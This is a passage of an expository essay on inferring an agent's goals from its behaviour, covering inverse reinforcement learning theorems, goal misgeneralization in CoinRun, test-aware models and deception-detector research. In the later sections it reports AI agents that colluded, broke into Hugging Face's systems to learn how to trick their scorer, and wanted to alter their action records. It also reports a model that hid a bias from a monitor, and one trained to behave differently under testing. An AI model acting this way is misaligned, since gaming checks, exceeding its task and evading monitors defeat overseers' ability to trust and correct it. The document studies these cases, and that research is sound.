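| Start to passage | 0 | ½ × 6 − 0 = 3 | 3 |
| Passage to cheese | 8 | ½ × 0 − 6 = −6 | 2 |

The route to the cheese is still worth 3 + ½ × 2 = 4, and the nest is still worth 3. Under the old rewards, the mouse cares about the cheese and not the passage, but under the new ones, entering the passage is as good as reaching the nest and the cheese is a small extra. The added terms cancel along every route, except for the potential of the starting point, which is the same for all routes from there. Computer scientists call this change *potential shaping*.

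### What more experiments can settle

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who can change the maze and watch the mouse again. In their model, the reward at each place doesn't depend on how the mouse got there. They distinguish ambiguity that new experiments can remove from ambiguity that would remain after any experiment.

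Suppose the mouse always passes up a distant nest for some nearby cheese. It may like cheese better, or it may like both equally and prefer the shorter walk. Moving the nest closer than the cheese would help to show which. Each new maze rules out some of the reward functions that fitted the earlier ones. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental*. They prove that a few well-chosen mazes can remove all of it if the experimenter can build any maze. They also show that when only certain mazes are available, choosing the most informative one at each stage is close to the best strategy.

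No experiment can distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places from rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 turns the first set into the second without changing the mouse's decisions. The reward function that is zero everywhere also fits every experiment. Amin and Singh call these ambiguities *representational*. They regard the choice of scale as superficial, and they don't require a method to recognise an agent that cares about nothing, since such an agent might behave in any way.

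Potential shaping creates a further ambiguity if rewards can depend on the step the mouse takes as well as the place it reaches. Suppose we block the passage so that the mouse can't reach the cheese. Under the new rewards, the mouse still gets 3 for entering the passage, but the same formula adds ½ × 6 − 6 = −3 for each step it spends waiting there. The discounted total is 3 − 1½ − ¾ − …, which comes to 0, as it would under the old rewards. So changing the maze doesn't help us tell the two sets of rewards apart, provided that the mouse discounts the future as before.

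### Goals and the ability to pursue them

So far the mouse has always done the best thing by its own standards. People often don't, so an observer who wants to infer their goals also has to work out how well they pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both.

They use the word *planner* for whatever turns an agent's goals into actions, including all its biases and mistakes. Formally, a planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and produces a policy. A planner and a reward function fit an agent with policy π if

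*p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose Rosa says she wants to stop smoking. She avoids cigarettes most of the time, buys a packet after a bad day at work, and throws half of it away the next morning. Each of the following accounts fits this behaviour.

| Account | What Rosa is after | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To stop smoking | Well on most days, badly after a hard one |
| Perfect planner | To do exactly what she does in each situation | She always takes the action with the highest reward |
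| Indifferent planner | Nothing | She would act this way whatever the rewards were |
| Perverse planner | To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Reversed | To go on smoking | She acts as the sensible planner would if she wanted to stop |

For the perfect planner, Armstrong and Mindermann give a reward of 1 to whatever action Rosa takes in each situation and 0 to every alternative. For the perverse planner, they use the same rewards with a minus sign. The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so it fits her behaviour with any reward function. So nothing Rosa does can rule out any goal unless we assume something about how she plans.

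More observation doesn't remove this ambiguity, unlike the experimental ambiguity in Amin and Singh's mazes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Rosa would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

The ambiguity matters to anyone trying to help Rosa. A helper who accepts the sensible account might hide her cigarettes, whereas one who accepts the reversed account might buy her more. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper who doesn't know Rosa's goals could do. They measure this by *regret*, which is how far an outcome falls short of the best one possible. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function on which the regret is at least half the maximum possible.

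### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Most people would expect it to favour the sensible account of Rosa. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows.

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit Rosa. A program for them needs only a short addition to apply the planner to the rewards and print her policy. So her policy is hardly more complex than the simplest account of her.
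2. A program for her policy needs only a few more lines to produce the perfect, indifferent or perverse account. So these three are nearly as simple as any account of her could be.
3. Changing the sensible account into the reversed one takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the rewards. So these two are about equally simple.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account took a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore reasonably consider only languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

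A bigger limitation is that "nearly as simple" may not be simple enough. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit in a program halves the probability of what it describes. If the sensible account were just 20 bits shorter than the indifferent one, it would start out about a million times as probable. To show that simplicity favours the wrong accounts, Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that the sensible account is more complex than the wrong ones, which they argue for but present as a conjecture.

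They mainly argue that a sensible account has to specify how large each of Rosa's biases is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include, for example, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people in experiments on rational choice changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Anyone giving a sensible account has to take a position on all this, and Rosa's policy doesn't determine which position to take.

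The argument is plausible but could fail. The shortest program for computing Rosa's policy may start with her real goals and weaknesses and work out what she will do. If so, the sensible account would already be part of that program, and specifying it would take almost no extra bits. Even then, the reversed account would need only a few more bits, which seems a weak reason to reject the idea that she wants to go on smoking.

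Dennett could object that the other accounts are useless for prediction. Someone who has seen a little of Rosa's life and thinks she wants to stop smoking can guess what she will do on holiday, whereas someone who thinks she wants nothing can't. This is a good reason to use the sensible account in practice. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Rosa would do on holiday, and could treat "she wants to stop" as only a convenient way to remember it.

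People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which the two call *normative assumptions*. They compare the need for these assumptions to David Hume's point that we can't deduce what ought to be from what is.

### What each model of behaviour leaves open

In practice, researchers choose a planner in advance. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what remains ambiguous under the most common planners, assuming unlimited data.

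One of these models describes agents that make mistakes, but seldom costly ones. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting optimally afterwards, a *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose β is 1. With the cheese worth 4 and the nest worth 3, the mouse goes for the cheese 73% of the time. If the nest were worth only 1, it would go for the cheese 95% of the time. A perfect mouse would choose the cheese every time in both cases, so its behaviour tells us less about how much it likes the nest. Another common model describes agents that value acting unpredictably as well as getting rewards.

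| What the observer assumes | What unlimited data then reveal |
|---|---|
| The agent is perfect, and uses every action that is equally good | Which policies are best, but usually not how the others rank |
| The agent is perfect, but may ignore some equally good actions | Not even all the best policies |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | How all policies rank |
| The agent also values unpredictability | How all policies rank |

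The last two models leave open only changes that don't affect how policies rank in the environment where the observer watched the agent. One is potential shaping. The other changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Suppose a lever gives the mouse sugar or grain with equal chances. Rewards of 10 for sugar and 0 for grain average 5, and so do rewards of 5 for each, so the mouse will press the lever equally often under either set of rewards. But if we change the lever so that it always gives sugar, pressing it is worth 10 under the first set and 5 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer can therefore safely use the inferred rewards in the same environment but not, in general, in a new one.

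All of this also assumes that the observer has chosen the right model. Skalse and Abate point out that the standard models don't match real human behaviour. Some errors in the model do little harm, but a small mistake about how an agent discounts the future or what its actions lead to can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards.

People's discounting may not even be consistent over time. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of joining a gym, where buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits has 30. The agent divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. But once the agent has bought the membership, exercising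 is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

The agent's behaviour depends on how it deals with this change of mind. A *resolute* agent sticks to its plan and exercises. A *naive* agent buys the membership but then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change and never joins. So three agents with the same rewards and discounting behave differently. An observer who saw the naive agent and assumed that its discounting was consistent might conclude that it valued owning a membership for its own sake.

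Even an observer with the right model of an agent that discounts inconsistently generally can't learn enough about its rewards to work out what it should do if it discounted consistently. This is a problem for anyone who wants to help people do what they would choose if they were less impatient.

### Rationality as an assumption

All these methods need an assumption about how well agents pursue their goals, much as Davidson's interpreter needs the principle of charity, and neither assumption comes from watching the agent. But Davidson thought nobody could have beliefs and desires without being largely rational, whereas Ramsey thought of expected value as an approximation. Skalse and Abate's models are also approximations, and researchers can replace them with better ones.

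Charity rules out the perverse account of Rosa, since we would have no reason to say that someone wanted things if she always acted to avoid getting them. But an interpreter who demanded only rationality would favour the perfect planner, who never makes a mistake. To reach the sensible account, an interpreter must also assume something about what people are likely to want. Davidson allowed for this when he presumed that similar causes lead people to value similar things. Most of us find it hard to imagine wanting both to buy cigarettes and to throw them away, each for its own sake.

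The ambiguity in these theorems is different from the one in Quine's argument. Quine's linguists disagree about how to put a villager's thoughts into English. In the umbrella example, everyone agrees that the relevant possibilities are rain and dry weather, but not on how likely Ruth thinks each one is. A perfect translation of everything she says about the weather would not by itself show that she values cake equally in all weathers. And even if we knew exactly how much the villager valued each outcome, we could still describe what is in his snare as a rabbit or as undetached rabbit parts.

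Another difference is that the villager has no reason to care which translation we use, while it matters a great deal to Rosa whether we help her stop smoking or continue. Quine also needed his behaviourism to conclude that there was no fact about which translation was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann show only that Rosa's policy doesn't determine her goals, so there may still be a fact about what they are.

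### Are preferences choices or mental states?

Economists disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. In the theory of *revealed preference*, which Armstrong and Mindermann trace to the economist Paul Samuelson, we assume that people choose rationally, and we infer their preferences from their choices. On a strictly behavioural reading, "Ruth prefers tea to coffee" just means that she would choose tea, whereas on a mental reading, her preference is an attitude that helps to explain that choice.

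One advantage of the behavioural reading is that it needs no claims about Ruth's mind. An economist who wants to know how much tea people will buy if the price goes up may not care why they buy it. The two accounts of her umbrella also aren't puzzling on this reading, since they summarise the same choices.

But the behavioural reading makes it hard to describe mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an agent's failure to reach a goal it could have reached doesn't show that it wanted to fail. When Anna opened the empty drawer to look for her keys, she didn't prefer an empty drawer to her keys. We could say that she chose "the drawer she thought held her keys", but that brings in her beliefs, which this reading was supposed to leave out.

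Behavioural economists raise similar doubts about cases that don't involve a factual error like Anna's. If someone will pay more for a box of chocolates after thinking about the last digits of her social security number, a strict behaviourist has to say her preferences have changed. It seems more natural to say that the number influenced her choice without making her want the chocolates any more. Defenders of revealed preference have replied to such criticisms, and treating people's choices as rational is often an acceptable approximation.

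The mental reading also has a drawback, since a representation theorem may then not describe anyone's actual mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that someone could satisfy Savage's axioms even if the probabilities and values the theorem gives her were not her real beliefs and desires. It adds that her really having those beliefs and desires may still be the best explanation of why her preferences fit the theorem so well. This inference is reasonable, but it goes beyond what choices alone can show, since the second account of Ruth's umbrella fits Ruth's choices as well as the first. To prefer the first account, we have to think that people's enjoyment of cake doesn't usually depend on the weather.

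Ruth could also tell us whether she thinks rain is more likely than not. Ramsey did not want to rely on people's reports of how strongly they believe things, partly because our firmest beliefs often come with hardly any feeling. But Ruth can say that rain seems more likely than dry weather without putting a number on her confidence. If she says so, and we have reason to think she is sincere, her report supports the second account in a way that none of her bets could.

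## Testing what a trained system is after

After training, an AI system may not pursue what its designers rewarded, because several goals may fit the behaviour that earned the reward. Its goals still look easier to interpret than Ruth's or Rosa's, because its designers choose the training rewards and can run the same system in as many situations as they like.

### The agent that ran past the coin

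*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to test what such an agent learns to pursue. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

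In training, an agent seeking the coin would have acted just like one trying to reach the end of the level and earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to move right because this was easier to learn. In Amin and Singh's terms, the ambiguity was experimental, since moving the coin was enough to distinguish the two goals.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can give the wrong impression of its goal, though. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin is often in the way, so even an agent that ignores it will sometimes run into it. The trained agent's higher rate may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

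The agent might also have been heading for the wall that had always stood beside the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests that it was moving right and not looking for a wall. But the system's *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, whether or not the coin was there. So the critic's estimates and the agent's movements fit different goals, neither of which the designers had intended.

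Agents went for the coin much more reliably when its position varied in training, even if just 2% of the levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

Some of the ambiguity is in what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That choice is a mistake only if the designers cared about the shape and not the colour, and the training was consistent with either.

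In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the keys outnumbered the chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues say that it had learned to pursue keys. The agent sometimes tried to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen and left the remaining chests shut, which supports their reading over the alternative that it wanted to open chests and still expected keys to be scarce.

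### Two models of the same patients

Even if we know what an agent is after, its choices in new conditions depend on what it believes will happen there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far past behaviour can predict those choices. They assume that the agent uses an internal model of what causes what to choose whatever it expects to turn out best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in its training conditions. The "model" is a mathematical description that fits the agent's behaviour and need not correspond to any particular part of the system.

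In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called X and Y, for a disease. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. Two of the types already have good blood pressure. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work.

| Patient type | Good blood pressure without the drug? | Without the drug | With the drug, on the first model | With the drug, on the second model |
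|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Y only | Y only | Y only |
| 2 | No | Y only | Neither | X only |
| 3 | No | X only | Y only | X only |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | Y only | X only |

Both models fit everything that happened in training, because they differ only about patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. On the first model, Y will work for 80% of patients taking the drug and X for 20%. On the second, Y will work for 40% and X for 80%. An AI will therefore choose Y if it has the first model and X if it has the second.

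The training data still limit how far apart the treatments can be. The drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4. Together they give Y a lead of 0.2, since type 1 is a fifth of all patients and only Y works for them. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients. If X worked for all of these and Y for none, Y's lead would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If Y worked for all of them and X for none, Y's lead would be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

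Bellot and colleagues calculate that Y's lead can't be lower than −0.4 and X's can't be lower than −0.8. Without any data, either could have been as low as −1. The second model gives Y a lead of −0.4, exactly at the lower bound, while the first gives Y a lead of 0.6, which is within the range. Since Y's lead could be positive or negative, an observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

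The prediction would be possible if more of the patients had already had good blood pressure. Let *k* be the proportion who did, and let *g* be Y's lead among them. An observer can be sure that the AI will choose Y if

*k* × *g* > 1 − *k*.

In the example, *k* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.5, so the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. For the left side to be larger with the same *g*, more than two thirds of the patients would need to have had good blood pressure. Watching the AI in several training environments can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's past behaviour rules out neither treatment if it learns only that something about blood pressure will change.

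So far, the observer has known the AI's criterion for success. Suppose instead that the AI has its own criterion for recovery, which is met in at least 90% of the cases where the doctors' test shows recovery. The bounds then widen to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how this criterion relates to the doctors' test, both bounds return to −1. The observer can therefore predict less when unsure of both the AI's goal and its beliefs than when unsure only of its beliefs.

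This is a case of underdetermination, because we could find out which treatment the AI prefers by treating some patients who take the drug. A follower of Quine could accept that there is a fact about which treatment it prefers, since the two models lead to different choices. But for safety, we would want to know the answer before treating anyone.

### Passing a finite number of tests

Developers can't test a language model in every situation it will meet. In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a theorem about what this leaves open. It makes three assumptions:

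1. The testers see how the system behaves in only a limited set of interactions.
2. The system may respond to cues that suggest it is being tested.
3. Two hypotheses about what it is after predict the same behaviour in all the tested interactions, but different behaviour elsewhere.

The tests therefore can't show which hypothesis is true. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the testers' messages and the system's replies. The testers' messages don't depend on what the system is after, and by the third assumption, the two hypotheses predict the same replies. So both hypotheses give every possible record the same probability.

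The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro justifies it on the grounds that testing is finite, but testing is finite for every system, whether or not the system responds to cues. Kripke's sceptic about addition relied on the same fact. We still trust a pocket calculator with sums nobody has tested, because we have no reason to expect it to follow a strange rule for them.

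The rival hypothesis is worth taking seriously because an agent may be relying on cues. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts the agent meets later. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another finds its way by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A third wants the shortest route and avoids the lava only where there are plenty of guardrails. All three behave safely in the tests, and another thousand layouts with guardrails wouldn't distinguish them.

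Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of a test and to behave differently when the same intention was only implicit. This shows that such a system is easy to make, but not that ordinary training often produces one.

A more useful result limits how differently a system can behave in tests and in use. Let *I* measure how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is being tested, and let *V* be the largest difference this can make to the probability of any kind of behaviour. Then

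*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If *I* is 0.02 (measured with natural logarithms), the probability of a dangerous action can be at most 0.2 higher in use than in tests. If *I* is 0, the two probabilities are equal. So testers can learn more by making their tests look like ordinary use than by adding tests that the system can recognise.

### Inferring a reward from a language model's text

Even if auditors can't identify a single goal, they can work out how probable different candidates are. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this for seven language models, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, that they had trained to write less toxic text. The reward came from a separate program that scored the text for toxicity. They then tried to infer this reward from what the models wrote.

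They took prompts from a collection of 99,000 and compared each trained model's continuation with the original model's. The method represents a text *o* as a list of numbers φ(*o*) and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ(*o*). The probability that the trained model's text *o*⁺ is better than the original model's text *o*⁻ is then

1 / (1 + exp(−α × θ · (φ(*o*⁺) − φ(*o*⁻)))),

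where α is a fixed scale. Weights θ that give the trained model's texts higher rewards become more probable. The auditors began with a wide range of possible weights and updated it in five rounds, each starting from the result of the last.

One measure of the remaining uncertainty is the sum of the logarithms of the variances of all the weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, this sum was −196 with one round and −897 with five. The drop of 701 is large, but many small reductions can add up to it. For example, halving the variance of each of 1,000 weights would lower the sum by 693.

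The narrower range did not make the method better at identifying which text in a pair came from the trained model. It was right 76.0% of the time with one round and 75.2% with five. In exact Bayesian inference, dividing the same evidence into rounds does not change the result. So unless the five rounds used more evidence, some of the narrowing must come from the method's approximations rather than from what the model wrote.

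Bou and colleagues got better evidence by using the inferred rewards to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxicity by producing broken fragments of text. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real reward. They got similar results when inferring a reward for helpfulness, but did not use that reward to train the model.

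So the method can recover a reward good enough to reproduce the training. But Bou and colleagues chose the original reward themselves, which made the answer easy to check, and they accept that weighted sums may be too simple for more complex goals. They also assume that the trained model tends to produce what it prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards implies that they could not have learned this from the model's text alone.

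### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Some researchers first ask whether a system is pursuing any goal at all. Langosco and colleagues used a method by Orseau and colleagues that compares two explanations of a path through a grid, either that an agent is trying to reach some square or that a device is following a rule that need not serve any goal. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it went to where its target used to be, and 0.07 when an agent got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point. Both agents failed to reach the target, but the method could distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from lacking ability.

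In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues developed a measure with degrees, based on how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it has a goal. Suppose a mouse chooses between two doors, with cheese behind one of them. Someone who guesses at random will be right half the time. If the mouse always finds the cheese, supposing that it wants cheese gives perfect predictions and a score of 1 bit. If it finds the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives each choice its true probability, and the score is

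1 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits.

If it finds the cheese half the time, the score is 0.

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may fail to find cheese however much it wants it, so a test of goals needs to account for ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues tested language models on parts of a task, estimated how well each model could do on the whole task if it used all its abilities, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities. The results were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

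This is an improvement, but it can't identify an unknown goal, because the researchers told the models what to aim for. A model with a low score might be pursuing something else or making little effort. It might also be able to do each part of the task but not combine them, which would still be a lack of ability.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that we can describe goals at any level of detail. For example, we could say the CoinRun agent is trying to finish the level, to keep moving right, or to press a certain button in each situation. If we allow goals as detailed as the last one, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation counts as perfectly goal-directed, like Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect planner.

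A score depends on which goals the researcher considers, but once the goals are listed, which of them best predicts the agent is an objective matter. Dennett would also have a reason to leave out the most detailed goals, since a goal that lists every button press is no shorter than a record of the behaviour. Several useful descriptions would still remain. "Finish the level" and "keep moving right" are both short, and the researcher would need a new kind of level, perhaps one that finishes on the left, to tell which predicts the agent better.

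### Strategy, habit or role-play

It is harder to tell what a language model is after, because most of what it does is produce text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem for programs meant to detect when a model is deceiving someone. Researchers need clear examples of deception to test such a detector. The paper defines deception as trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, so a false statement alone is not enough.

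Behaviour that looks strategic may instead be a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, a learned habit is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

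In a less obvious case, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing that way. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say that someone would have to investigate.

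The model may also be playing a part. One honesty test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, as a secret agent guarding classified documents. When the President asked whether the documents were safe after a possible breach, Gemini assured him that they were. The test counts this as dishonest, but Gemini also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed AI researchers.

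A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt had convinced Gemini, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

The researchers separate these explanations by changing the prompt and seeing what else changes. After the secret-agent prompts, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Gemini was less persistent in claiming to be Qwen when asked to *pretend* to be Qwen than when told that it was Qwen. These results support role-play as the explanation for the secret-agent case and a changed belief for the case where Gemini was told it was Qwen. Sometimes the model's own words are enough to tell the explanations apart. Another Google model, Gemma 3, gave the wrong answer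 to a question after the user claimed that the right one would help to build a weapon, but then often explained that it was trying to get in the user's way. When it explained this, it was hardly trying to deceive the user.

These tests work like the ones on the man at the pump and have a similar weakness. A new prompt meant only to reveal what was already there may change the model's beliefs or start a new role-play. And a model that was lying strategically might maintain its claims as firmly as one that believed them.

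Smith and colleagues point out that animals are in one respect easier to interpret than language models. We can usually assume that an animal wants things like food and safety, and then work out its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, we are unsure both what it wants and what it believes. The researchers use Dennett's approach to beliefs, and accept that it may not give a belief an exact content, as with Anna's belief about her keys.

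They think it may help to study models that take actions as well as talk, since actions can conflict with what a model says.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published that August, draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

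METR concluded that the agents' main motive for the attack was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The attack grew out of their joint efforts to fool the scorer. Another possible motive was to steal solutions to their tasks, since some of them had worked together on real solutions, especially in the first hours. But many of the agents had tasks that happened to be impossible, and many were already confident of this, so they had little use for a solution.

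The agents had even found a way to produce the data that was supposed to prove success. They thought they couldn't just submit it because the scorer would check how they had got it, but OpenAI had not included this check. As with Anna and her keys, we can make sense of what they did only by mentioning a false belief.

Agents also joined in to help one another. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought that the research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk for the sake of the group. This suggests that they cared about more than their own scores, though this evidence is weaker because the agents who recruited them often chose ones with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose.

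The agents may instead have been following instructions, treating messages from other agents as orders. They gave each other assignments, and a researcher told METR that their training had in some cases included working with other agents. The investigation did not cover this possibility.

Many agents wanted to alter the records of their actions, which raises the question of whether they were hiding what they did from people. Whenever METR saw an agent give a reason, it was to fool the scorer. The agents did not seem interested in altering their written reasoning, although anyone with the full records could read it. This counts against a careful plan to deceive OpenAI's staff, but METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning.

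Several of these motives could be true together. Like the man at the pump, an agent could break in to learn about the scorer, and learn about the scorer to get a passing score. METR's evidence is strongest for the first of these steps. It is less clear whether a given agent wanted the passing score for itself, for the group, or because another agent had given it the job.

The evidence also has weaknesses. As Smith and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what leads to its actions. There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had lied.

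More tests might have distinguished between the remaining motives. Suppose an agent learned that the scorer did not check how answers were obtained. If the agent cared only about its own score, it would submit its answer and stop. If it wanted to help the others, it would tell them first, and if it was following orders, it might carry on until another agent released it. The investigators could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

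## Would facts inside the agent settle the matter?

When several accounts of an agent's goals fit everything it does, the natural next step is to look inside the agent. Philosophers imagined doing this long before anyone could, by supposing they knew every physical fact about a person. AI researchers are now in a similar position, because they can record every number in a language model while it decides what to do.

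### An artificial man

In "The Material Mind" (1973), Davidson supposes that scientists understand the human body so well that they can build a man, Art, from water and other common materials. Art bleeds when cut, winces at a pinprick and answers questions, and nobody could tell by watching or talking to him that he was made in a laboratory. His makers can explain all his movements by physics alone.

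Davidson thinks Art's makers would still know surprisingly little about his mind. They copied a human body without using any laws linking brain states with beliefs. To find out whether Art is angry, or whether he believes that Beethoven died in Vienna, they would have to interpret what he does, as they would with anyone else.

Suppose Art's makers discover exactly which sights and sounds lead him to say "That's a whale". They still wouldn't know what he means by "whale". Davidson asks what Art would say if he learned that the thing in the water was not a mammal. The makers can't interpret his answer until they know what he means by "mammal", and that word raises the same problem. Art might also call something tiny a whale because he thinks he is looking through the wrong end of a telescope. So the makers have to interpret all his dispositions together, rather than match the word with one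 part of his brain and read off its meaning. Knowing his circuits lets them predict what he would say in situations that never arise, but they still have to interpret the predicted words.

Davidson holds that each event in Art's mind is a physical event, and that two agents who were physically alike in every way couldn't differ mentally. He denies only that physics could give a general description that applies to everyone who wants, say, coffee with whipped cream, and to nobody else. He compares this with a result about truth. A consistent and rich enough language can describe each of its own true sentences one at a time, but it can't contain a predicate that applies to all of them and to nothing else.

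The whale example is a good argument against reading meanings off the brain one at a time, but it leaves open whether facts about the brain could favour one complete interpretation over another. Davidson himself gives such facts a lot of weight. He says that if we opened Art up and found a radio receiver through which somebody else was controlling him, we would no longer be tempted to credit him with a mind. If facts inside an agent can show that he wants nothing, it is hard to see why they couldn't show that he wants one thing rather than another. If Karl and Ivan, the two pumpers who each had a motive in reserve, behaved alike in every situation, only something inside them could show which motive was idle in each.

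### Suppes: the same troubles in physics

Patrick Suppes, a philosopher and psychologist, ran experiments on decision-making with Davidson more than twenty years before writing about Art. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) agrees that psychology is not reducible to physics, but he thinks Davidson exaggerates the difference between the two sciences. Davidson contrasts psychology with a physics of strict laws and closed systems. Suppes replies that the fundamental laws of modern physics are nearly all statistical and that physicists seldom study closed systems.

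He also thinks psychologists have serious statistical laws of their own. In one simple model of how children learn a concept, a child either has grasped it or hasn't. Before grasping it, the child answers correctly with probability *p*. After each trial there is a chance *c* that the child grasps it, and from then on every answer is right. The probability of a correct answer on trial *n* is therefore

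1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹.

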